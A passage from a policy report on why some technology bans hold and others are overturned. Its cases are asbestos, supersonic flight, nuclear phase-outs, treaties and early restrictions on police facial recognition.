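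They have some time to decide. BBC Science Focus found no group known to be trying to make mirror life in 2026, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. WHO thinks the ability to make it is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. But Oehm worries that scientists working on other problems will cross some of the possible limits before anyone has chosen one.

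## Bans that were overturned or repealed: asbestos, supersonic flight and nuclear power, 1973 to 2026

Asbestos, supersonic airliners and nuclear power stations all had makers and customers when governments restricted them. Courts and later governments have since undone several of those restrictions, or have started to. By contrast, nobody sells mirror bacteria, so banning them now would cost no company any revenue.

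### The asbestos ban that failed in court

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and most chemicals, and manufacturers used it in insulation, cement, pipes and brakes. People who breathe in the fibres can develop lung cancer, scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. These diseases usually appear decades after exposure.

In 1979 the EPA began work on an asbestos rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law that lets it restrict chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk". In 1989, after reviewing more than a hundred studies, it issued a ban on nearly all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages ending in 1996. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down most of the rule.

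In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos kills people but objected to how EPA had arrived at a ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately, and it listed options from warning labels to a total ban. The court read this to mean that EPA had to start with the mildest option, work out its costs and benefits, and move up only if that option left too much risk. EPA had compared only two situations, no new rules and no asbestos. It had not calculated the costs and benefits of the options in between because it believed that no level of exposure was safe, but the court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

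The costs also troubled the judges. EPA expected the whole rule to save 148 lives, after discounting those saved in later years, for $450 million to $800 million, or about $3 million to $5 million per life. But the court looked at each product separately, and some bans cost far more per life saved. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. These figures were high partly because EPA counted only the lives saved in the first thirteen years, although a young worker exposed during that period might fall ill long after it ended.

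EPA had also declined to study the dangers of the substitutes. Brakes accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths the rule would prevent, and the judges said they would have been tempted to uphold the ban on asbestos brakes if the numbers had been the only thing in dispute. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes. But according to an engineering study EPA had commissioned, replacement brakes without asbestos might not work safely in older cars. EPA had not estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, whose manufacture exposes workers to another carcinogen.

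The court's concern about substitutes was reasonable, as groundwater contamination from the petrol additive MTBE later showed. Its demand that EPA estimate the cost of every milder option was much harder to meet. EPA had faced easier legal tests when it restricted leaded petrol and DDT.

Little of the asbestos ban survived. The rule still forbids new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. EPA had to ask the court to clarify how its ruling affected products in the first stage of the ban, such as roofing felt and vinyl floor tiles (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). In the end, the ban covered a handful of products that companies had already stopped making.

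The ruling discouraged EPA from trying again. The legal scholar Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the act a "dead letter" after the asbestos case. EPA did not attempt another such ban until Congress rewrote the act in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome".

### Why Americans stopped using asbestos anyway

American asbestos consumption peaked at 803,000 tonnes in 1973 and averaged about 550 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, according to the US Geological Survey (2020). About nine tenths of the decline came before the EPA issued its ban in 1989, so neither the ban nor the court ruling against it can explain most of the decline.

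Lawsuits were a major cause of the decline in asbestos use. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, and thousands of other workers then sued. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it. Any manufacturer that kept using asbestos risked similar claims, and glass fibre and other substitutes were becoming easier to buy. Narrower federal rules also discouraged the use of asbestos, including a 1973 ban on some sprayed insulation and increasingly strict limits on workplace dust.

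The last American asbestos mine closed in 2002. By 2018 only the chlorine industry was still buying the raw fibre, for screens that separate the gas from salt water (USGS, *Minerals Yearbook—2018*). In 2024 the industry used an estimated 110 tonnes, all from stockpiles (Flanagan 2025, *Asbestos*).

These figures leave out asbestos in imported goods such as brake pads, so they overstate the decline somewhat. Liability also depends on having courts where sick workers can win. Worldwide, asbestos use was still about 930,000 tonnes in 2025, down from about 2 million in 2000, according to USGS's *Asbestos* (2026). Brazil's supreme court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos was unconstitutional, and it confirmed the ruling in 2023. In 2024 the state of Goiás, home to the country's only producer, gave the industry five more years, starting when the company and the state agree on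 a plan to close the mine. By September 2025 they had not agreed on one.

### The narrower ban of 2024

EPA tried again in March 2024 with a partial ban. It covers the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos American industry still imported: chlorine production, gaskets, and some brakes and brake parts. Most chlorine plants have about five years to convert, and a company with several plants can have up to twelve years to convert the last one. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

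The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, a process that could have taken two and a half years, but dropped the plan that July (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025)). The case then went ahead in the Fifth Circuit, where chemical industry associations argued that the ban was too strict, and a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it was too weak.

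On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit threw out all the challenges without considering whether the ban was lawful, because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them. The industry associations had written hardly more than a sentence about this. Gelman (2026), a lawyer who represents injured workers, writes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one. Gelman calls the ban the first on asbestos under the act to survive an appeal.

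EPA may have been lucky, because in September 2026 the same court struck down its rule on methylene chloride, a paint stripper and industrial solvent, after companies challenged it (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The asbestos judges noted that decision but declined to discuss what it meant for later cases. The asbestos ban is in force, but no court has yet approved the reasoning behind it.

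### A speed limit for a noise problem

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge on their way to the ground and are heard as a loud double crack called a sonic boom. In 1964 the American government tested the public's tolerance by flying fighter jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, usually producing eight booms a day. Thousands of residents complained. In 1973 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States. So when Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, began passenger flights in 1976, it had to slow down before it reached the American coast.

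The FAA said at the time that its objection was to the sonic boom. It banned supersonic speed rather than limiting the boom because it could not say how much boom people would accept, and nobody knew how to control one reliably. It also foresaw that aircraft might one day fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground.

Aircraft can now fly faster than sound, within limits, without a sonic boom reaching the ground, because sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. Sound moves at about 295 metres a second at a height of 11 kilometres, and at about 340 near the ground. An aircraft flying at that height at Mach 1.15 (1.15 times the local speed of sound) covers about 339 metres a second, which is faster than sound in the air around it but no faster than sound at ground level. Its shock waves bend as they sink into warmer air, and at this speed they curve back upwards before they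 reach the surface. Engineers call this Mach cutoff. The exact limit depends on wind and temperature, so pilots would need good weather data along the whole route.

The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique on 10 February 2025, as NASA had in earlier tests. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), people on the ground may still hear a low rumble about as loud as background street noise. An aircraft using the technique at Mach 1.15 would be roughly a third faster than an ordinary jet but much slower than Concorde, which flew at about Mach 2.

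NASA's experimental X-59 instead has a long, thin shape meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people hear a soft thump even at higher speeds. Nobody has yet shown that an airliner could do the same, and the FAA's new proposal would not allow one to make even this quieter boom over land.

The 1973 rule limited speed, so even a quieter aircraft could not fly supersonically over land. Companies could get permits for test flights, but each permit covered one aircraft in one small area and did not allow commercial service. The FAA now calls the ban an unnecessary restraint on the industry. It probably discouraged private investment, since an airliner that must fly slowly over land has fewer profitable routes. Research continued, much of it by NASA. Supersonic airliners also had other problems. Congress had stopped funding an American one in 1971, two years before the ban, and Concorde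 burned so much fuel that only 14 entered airline service.

New technology made repeal possible, but a political decision started it. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban so that the United States would lead the world in supersonic flight. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August (Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026)). Under the proposal, operators could exceed the speed of sound if they first showed that the pressure change on the ground would stay below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 pounds per square foot for Concorde's boom. The proposal would therefore replace the ban on supersonic speed with a limit on sonic booms. Such a limit could have rewarded quieter designs from the start if the FAA had known in 1973 where to set it.

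The 1973 ban remains law until the FAA issues a final rule. Congress is also considering a bill on the subject, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). A final rule would not be enough to start supersonic passenger flights, because the FAA still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing. It planned to propose these later in 2026, and the president's order gives it until June 2027 to finish. The FAA expects no manufacturer to apply for approval of a new aircraft based on the first rule alone.

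### Five nuclear phase-outs

Accidents prompted most decisions to give up nuclear power. Sweden held a referendum in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Italy voted in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany sped up its closures in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Belgium and Taiwan adopted their phase-outs after elections brought anti-nuclear parties into government.

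| Country | Phase-out adopted | Closures | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1980 | two of 12 reactors under the policy, in 1999 and 2005 | parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010 and more reactors in 2023 |
| Italy | 1987 | all by 1990 | a 2009 plan to build again failed in a 2011 referendum; the government sent parliament a new bill in 2025 |
| Germany | 2002 | all by April 2023 | longer operation agreed in 2010, withdrawn in 2011 |
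| Belgium | 2003 | five of seven reactors, 2022–2025 | law repealed in May 2025 |
| Taiwan | 2017 | all by May 2025 | voters removed the legal deadline in 2018; longer licences possible since May 2025 |

Sweden went further than most countries in restricting nuclear power. From 1987 to 2006, Swedish law made it a crime to draw up plans or cost estimates for a new reactor, which critics called the "thought ban". Parliament voted 174 to 172 in June 2010 to end the nuclear phase-out.

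Germany reversed its nuclear policy twice. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out with the power companies in 2000 and made it law in 2002. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. The Fukushima accident followed within months, about 250,000 people marched against nuclear power, and Merkel immediately closed eight of the 17 reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans favoured the phase-out. By the final closure, 59 per cent thought it was wrong, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD.

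In Belgium and Taiwan, too, worries about energy supply and climate change had become stronger than the fear of an accident. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Belgium decided to keep its two newest reactors running until 2035. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel by sea, so it would be vulnerable to a Chinese blockade.

### What Germany's phase-out cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimate that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, more than half of it from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels.

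The researchers estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They collected hourly data on German electricity from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of individual power plants. A machine learning model used these data to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the nuclear closures. The difference between the two predictions showed that the lost nuclear power was replaced mostly by coal plants, along with imports from neighbouring countries. The researchers then calculated the extra fuel costs, carbon emissions and local air pollution.

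Jarvis and colleagues' working paper of January 2020 put the cost at about $12 billion a year, which is higher than their published estimate. Commentators still often cite its estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, as in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). The cost estimate in the published version is less certain, but the conclusion is the same. The benefits would exceed the cost only if policymakers greatly overestimated the likelihood or cost of a nuclear accident.

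Defenders of the phase-out point out that German emissions fell while the reactors were closing. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) report that electricity from coal rose from 272 terawatt-hours in 2011 to 299 in 2013, then dropped to 241 by 2018. This is consistent with the claim by Jarvis and colleagues that coal use would have fallen further if the reactors had kept running.

Morris (2019) has a better reply in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, arguing that Germany would not have built as many wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. Between 2010 and 2018, German wind and solar output grew by 92 terawatt-hours, while nuclear output fell by 65. In France, which kept its reactors, wind and solar output grew by only 27 terawatt-hours. If Morris is right, the cost study's comparison is unfair, because its model assumes the same amount of wind and solar power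 with or without the closures.

France is a weak comparison, though, because it already got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and had little coal to replace. Germany's history also counts against Morris, at least for the closures of 2011. When Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors in 2010, it aimed to get 35 per cent of electricity from renewables by 2020, and it kept that target after Fukushima. Morris's argument is more convincing for the original phase-out, since the coalition that negotiated it also introduced generous payments for renewable power. Jarvis and colleagues measured the later closures, so they seem to be right in their main finding that Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants and people died from the extra pollution.

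### Changing the law does not bring back the industry

A parliament can repeal a nuclear phase-out quickly, but building a reactor takes many years and requires a site, a licence, lenders, specialist suppliers and experienced engineers. Some of these disappear once companies believe the industry has no future.

Sweden lost more reactors after it repealed its phase-out than before. From January 2011, companies could apply to build replacements. But electricity was cheap and reactors were heavily taxed, so no one built a replacement and the owners closed four more reactors by the end of 2020. Parliament has since offered state loans and price guarantees. Vattenfall, the state-owned power company, chose two possible suppliers of small reactors in 2025 and hopes to have the first reactor running in the mid-2030s, about 25 years after the repeal.

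Belgium closed two more reactors in autumn 2025, months after it repealed its phase-out law. Their owner, the French company Engie, had spent years preparing to shut them and did not want to build new ones.

Taiwan's last reactor, at Maanshan, shut down on 17 May 2025, four days after the legislature voted to allow longer licences. In August nearly three quarters of voters in a referendum supported restarting the plant if regulators found it safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government later accepted that a restart might be feasible. The owner first has to inspect equipment more than forty years old, and it expected the inspection to take up to two years.

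Germany has even less left to restart. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the phase-out a mistake, but the former operators say they will not return to nuclear power. They have taken apart important equipment, and in October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, which ran until the end of 2021. Italy has had no working reactor since 1990, so most of the people who ran its plants have retired. It would need a new workforce and a new regulator, although Italian firms have kept some skills by working on reactors abroad.

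A phase-out can become hard to reverse even when the law behind it is weak. In the United States, for example, manufacturers did not return to asbestos after winning in court.

### How long the restrictions lasted

The 1989 asbestos ban lasted about two years before a court overturned it because EPA had not done the analysis the law required. The ban on supersonic flight has lasted 53 years but is now close to repeal, because engineers found a way to avoid the sonic boom and a president wanted a supersonic industry. Sweden's nuclear phase-out lasted 30 years and Belgium's 22, until politicians came to worry more about energy and the climate than about accidents. Five countries left the landmine treaty after their fears changed in a similar way, and some American cities have repealed bans on facial recognition as their priorities changed.

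How long a restriction stayed in law is a poor guide to what happened to the technology. Taiwan's legal deadline for closing its reactors was in force for less than two years, yet every reactor closed on schedule because the government let their licences run out. Belgium's law was in force more than ten times as long, but two of the country's reactors are still running.

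## Why some bans last: explanations tested against the cases

Courts and later governments undid some restrictions, while others have lasted for decades against equally determined opponents. Explanations of the difference usually rely on one or more of eight conditions:

- *Substitute:* another product does the same job at an acceptable cost.
- *Few suppliers:* officials have only a handful of factories, laboratories or ports to watch.
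- *Visible harm:* the public can see the damage and wants something done.
- *Cheap detection:* outsiders can easily tell when someone breaks the rule.
- *Industry support:* some firms gain from the ban, or at least accept it.
- *Moral norm:* people think the activity is wrong, whatever the law says.
- *Payments:* someone compensates those who lose by the ban.
- *Outsider penalty:* countries that stay out of a treaty lose trade or something else they value.

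In the table, "yes" means the condition held when governments adopted the restriction or soon afterwards, and "part" means it held for some uses or some of the people involved.

| Case | Substitute | Few suppliers | Visible harm | Cheap detection | Industry support | Moral norm | Payments | Outsider penalty | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US cars | yes | yes | no | part | part | no | no | no | yes |
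| DDT, US farms | yes | yes | part | part | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Germ weapons | part | part | no | no | no | yes | no | no | Soviet Union broke it |
| Chemical weapons | part | part | yes | part | yes | yes | part | yes | mostly |
| Landmines | part | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | five members left |
| CFCs | part | yes | part | yes | part | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Human cloning | yes | part | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no known breach |
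| Embryo editing | part | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | broken by 2018 |
| Asbestos, US 1989 | part | no | yes | part | no | no | no | no | mostly struck down |
| Supersonic flight, US | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 53 years, repeal proposed |
| Nuclear power, Germany | part | yes | yes | yes | part | part | no | no | yes |
| Worst pesticides, Sri Lanka | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
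| All farm chemicals, Sri Lanka | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | mostly lifted in seven months |

Many of these ratings are debatable, but they are good enough to show that no single condition explains the outcomes.

### The hardest case for each explanation

The two Sri Lankan cases are the best evidence that substitutes matter. The country used import controls both times, but only the bans that left farmers a substitute lasted. The later ban, which left them none, was also far more sudden, so substitutes may not account for the whole difference.

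CFCs are the hardest case for this explanation. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives made policy easier long before the Montreal Protocol. That is true of spray cans, but governments agreed to the first cuts before several other large uses had a replacement. A ban can help create a substitute if companies have a plausible candidate and the ban gives them enough time to develop it.

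Leaded petrol is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a few suppliers are easy to control. Ethyl and its owners dominated the additive business and kept their product on sale for decades after the first deaths. A small group of producers is easy to inspect, but each has a lot to lose and can afford lawyers and research that favours its product.

Asbestos is the hardest case for the theory that bans last when the harm is visible, because the judges who struck down the ban accepted that asbestos kills people. Syria is the hardest case for the theory that bans last when violations are easy to detect, because its hidden chemical weapons programme continued after it was exposed. The American ban on DDT has outlasted the companies' opposition, which shows that a ban can last without industry support.

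The secret Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a strong moral norm does not guarantee compliance with a ban. Defenders of norms could reply that Soviet leaders hid the programme because they knew how others would judge it. Payments to China did not prevent illegal production of CFC-11 there. Penalties on countries outside a treaty are not always necessary, since every country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars without a treaty that provided for such penalties.

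Of the explanations tested, the availability of an acceptable substitute fits the cases best. All five restrictions with a "yes" in that column lasted for decades, and the only one with a "no" collapsed within months. But it is easier to recognise a substitute as acceptable once people are used to it, so the column probably makes the explanation look stronger than it is. The supersonic ban is also close to repeal because engineers found a way to avoid the harm, a factor the table doesn't include.

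### Do treaties work in general?

A team led by Steven Hoffman, a global health law specialist at York University in Toronto, collected the quantitative studies of treaties among three or more countries and published its analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

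| Policy area | Result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | consistently had the intended effects |
| Environment | no measurable effect |
| Human rights | no measurable effect |
| Humanitarian crises | no measurable effect |
| Maritime issues | no measurable effect |
| Security | no measurable effect |

Some treaties seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it to win diplomatic favour and then faced few consequences for ignoring it.

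The team also looked for features that made treaties outside trade and finance work better. They found no detectable effect from procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency, but treaties did work better when a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that future treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without such enforcement.

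That seems too strong. An average for environmental treaties can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol among many failures. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result into a statistic that shows how clearly it differs from zero. This statistic depends on a study's precision as well as the size of the effect, so it does not measure how much good a treaty did. Enforcement was also not assigned to treaties at random. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, distinguishes "benign" problems, on which countries want much the same thing, from "malign" ones, on which their interests clash. If governments accept penalties mainly when they already agree, enforcement will look more effective than it is.

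One of the team's findings is also hard to reconcile with its advice. Treaties had their largest effects around the time they were signed, and their legal entry into force had no detectable effect. Penalties can rarely be used that early, so publicity and pressure during the negotiations may explain part of the effect. Still, the result on oversight fits the record on chemical weapons, where inspectors have been much better at finding violations than other governments have been at punishing them.

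### Barrett's account of why countries join

The economist Scott Barrett starts with the problem of getting countries to join a treaty, which comes before enforcing it. A treaty binds only the countries that join, and a country that stays out can enjoy the benefits without contributing.

Suppose ten countries are considering a ban. Each country that joins gives up 5 units of benefit, and its restraint provides 1 unit to every country, including itself. If all ten join, each receives 10 and gives up 5, which leaves it 5 better off than with no ban. But a country that leaves still receives 9 from the others and gives up nothing, so it gains 4 by leaving. However many others join, a country that stays out keeps 5 and loses only the 1 its own restraint would have provided. Every country therefore prefers to stay out, and the ban never starts.

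Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.6 for each member.

| Other countries already in | Joining | Staying out, no penalty | Staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 3.6 |

Staying out is still slightly better when six others have joined, but joining is better once seven have, and its advantage grows with each new member. The ban now has two stable outcomes, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does. If the penalty were only 0.4 per member, an outsider facing nine members would lose 3.6 and save 4, so the penalty would never be large enough to make joining worthwhile.

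A treaty can make it easier for the first countries to join by taking effect only when enough of them have ratified it. If there are ten countries and the threshold is eight, a country that ratifies early risks nothing, because it has no obligations until seven others have ratified too. Once eight have joined, the last two also do better by joining. The Montreal Protocol had such a threshold, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that its members never had to carry out their threat to cut off trade. Similarly, a treaty on pollution from ships lets ports turn away oil tankers that fail to meet its standards, and Barrett (2024) reports that tankers meeting them now carry more than 99 per cent of the oil shipped by sea.

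The worked example simplifies by assuming that all ten countries are identical, that each chooses only once whether to join, that everyone knows the numbers, that nobody cheats after joining, and that the trade restrictions cost members nothing. Real outsiders may also retaliate. If each member also lost 0.6 for every outsider, a country would gain from joining only once eight others had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, prove that when outsiders retaliate, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so a cautious government that has no idea what the rest will do is safer staying out.

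They also tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. In one version, any single player could force the group into a game with trade penalties. In the other, the penalties applied only if enough players voted for them, and those who voted for them had to cooperate. When the gains from trade were small, all 20 groups in the first version tried the penalties, but fewer than half cooperated. In the second, three quarters of the groups tried the penalties and cooperated. The result supports thresholds over threats by one country acting alone, although students playing for a few euros are a weak guide to how diplomats behave.

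China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol until its members had agreed to set up a fund for developing countries, so the treaty's trade restrictions alone were evidently not enough to persuade them. Barrett accepts that the treaty had other advantages, including manufacturers that were well placed to sell the replacements.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change lacked an effective penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part, so in effect it could decide how large its penalty would be. Trade penalties would have been harder to use for climate change, because nearly everything a country sells involves some emissions. Barrett also warns that the more severe a threat is, the less likely governments are to carry it out, and that countries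 outside the treaty may see the punishment as illegitimate and start a trade war.

### Technologies that people gave up without a treaty

Countries and companies sometimes hold back from a technology even when no treaty requires it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but refrained because of ethical concerns or risks to others, and has studied three of them in detail. AI Impacts hopes the cases will help predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development.

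Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Within three years, the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than fifty. But most climate scientists opposed the technology, campaigners organised against particular trials, and neither of the two attempts to run an outdoor test between 2010 and early 2023 succeeded. Governments say they know too little about the risks to go ahead, and much of that ignorance is due to the opposition to experiments.

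In its second case, nuclear power, the group estimates that some countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year in value, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, adds that restrictions can make a technology worse. Until about 1970, reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. This helps explain why repealing a phase-out does so little to bring reactors back.

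In the third case, human challenge trials, researchers infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had been approved in the usual way. Part of the reason is that the ethics boards and regulators who approve research get blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine arrives early.

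Nobody was in a position to collect most of these large sums. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, after its costs. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone who breathes it, not just the reactor's owner. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more by selling their vaccines two months sooner, since demand was not changing that quickly. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says the real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

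This doubt seems right, and it limits what the studies can prove. They show that norms and regulators can delay something of great value to society, but they provide much less evidence about whether the same forces would stop a company that expected to keep the profits. The covid example also shows that stopping a technology can lead to deaths.

### Research on planned phase-outs

Researchers who study technology policy mostly want to know instead how governments can wind down something already in wide use. Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of "phase-out" as a bridging concept for sustainability*, trace how the idea of phase-out spread from toxic pollution to climate change, which is why much of the recent work is about coal, oil and gas.

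A phase-out rules out one technology and leaves people to choose among the rest, whereas a mandate requires a particular one (Cantillon 2023). A phase-out lets buyers find the cheapest replacement, but it also lets them pick a bad one, as American refiners did with MTBE. Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021) point out in *From terminating to transforming* that countries banned DDT while their total use of pesticides was growing, so the bans removed one chemical but left farming as dependent on chemicals as before.

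*Decline by design* (Newell, Trencher and colleagues, 2025) compared policies in ten countries that reduce the use of carbon-intensive technologies, whether or not that was their stated aim. Stricter, faster and broader policies had larger estimated effects on emissions, as expected. More surprisingly, the study found little evidence that policies aimed directly at a technology work better than indirect ones. Leaded petrol fits this finding, since exhaust rules that did not mention lead created the market for unleaded fuel.

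Imposing a ban quickly makes it harder to sustain politically, as Sri Lanka's sudden ban on farm chemicals showed. Estimates of emissions leave out this risk, but a ban that doesn't last won't have its full estimated effect.

### Partial and total bans

A total ban is simpler to state and often simpler to police. If nobody may own a landmine, finding one is enough to show a violation, whereas an inspector looking for germ weapons must also ask what the material is for.

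Partial bans are easier to adopt because they exempt the people who would fight a ban hardest or suffer most from it. The exemption for malaria control made it possible to include DDT in a treaty. Governments that insisted on banning every kind of human cloning got no treaty. If American regulators had waited for a suitable unleaded fuel for small aircraft before banning leaded gasoline in cars, they might still not have banned it.

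In 1994 Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would get either small commitments from many countries or large commitments from a few ("broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", in the words of VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*). The Montreal Protocol avoided this trade-off by starting with modest cuts and including a way to make them stricter.

Exemptions risk becoming permanent. Those for leaded aircraft fuel and for methyl bromide in ports have lasted for decades. An exemption also weakens the pressure to find a substitute, because the remaining market may be too small to repay the research.

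Farming exemptions for methyl bromide nearly disappeared because other governments had to approve each renewal. European governments, however, could grant their own emergency pesticide permits, and they kept renewing them. So the number of exemptions a ban starts with matters less than who has to justify keeping them, and to whom.

A weakness of total bans is that a member with one pressing need for the technology has to leave altogether. Finland might have stayed in the landmine treaty if members had been allowed to lay minefields along a threatened border. But every country with a hostile neighbour could have claimed the same exemption, and those are the countries most likely to lay mines.

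### Why the cases give no success rate

About half of the bans in the table have held, but that share is not a reliable estimate for all bans. The table covers well-known cases that somebody found interesting enough to study, and an unknown number of others are left out because records are missing. AI Impacts found its examples by brainstorming and asking around, then chose promising ones to investigate. This is a sensible way to find out whether restraint ever happens, but it cannot show how often.

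Even the number of cases depends on how we divide them. Leaded petrol could be one success, a failure in the 1920s followed by a success in the 1990s, or about two hundred national decisions. Nuclear power could be one row or five. With eight conditions and thirteen rows, it is also easy to find a pattern that fits every case by chance, especially when you already know how each case ended.

Kerr and Winskel (2022) reviewed past energy phase-outs to help Britain replace fossil-fuel heating. In *Have we been here before?*, they warn that arguments from analogy tend to be "partial and anecdotal" and can mislead, and they suggest drawing on a fuller range of evidence. For bans in general, that would mean listing restrictions from legal records before their outcomes are known, including those that have attracted little attention, and then following them all.

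## Restrictions already placed on AI and how they have held, 2019 to 2026

American cities began banning police facial recognition in 2019, and in 2026 two leading AI companies paused some of their work. Most restrictions on AI are too new to show how long they last, but there is already a fair amount of evidence on whether people obey them.

### Police facial recognition

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image against a database of photographs. The digital rights group EFF supported the ban because the software misidentified women and people of colour more often than others, and because police might soon use it to track people in real time. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) traces the ordinance to a 2014 case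 in which six officers forced Denise Green out of her car at gunpoint after a number-plate reader mistook it for a stolen one.

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition was partial. City departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information from it, but private companies may, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). The airport and port are exempt. The police said they were not using facial recognition (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), so the ban changed little for them.

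San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition did not entirely stop officers from using it. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that they had asked other police forces to run at least five searches for them since the ban. None produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had a similar ban, had received results from at least 13 searches. These are small numbers for several years of police work, though they include only the searches that reporters could find.

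Virginia's ban on the use of facial recognition by local police lasted one year. From July 2021 police needed the state legislature's permission to use it, which the legislature had not given. Police complained that they had lost a useful tool, and a new law let them use it again from July 2022 for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a body. The software must score at least 98 per cent in federal accuracy tests, and police may not use it to track people in live video. Better software could resolve the objection about accuracy, much as quieter flight resolved the objection to supersonic aircraft, but the objection to live tracking remained.

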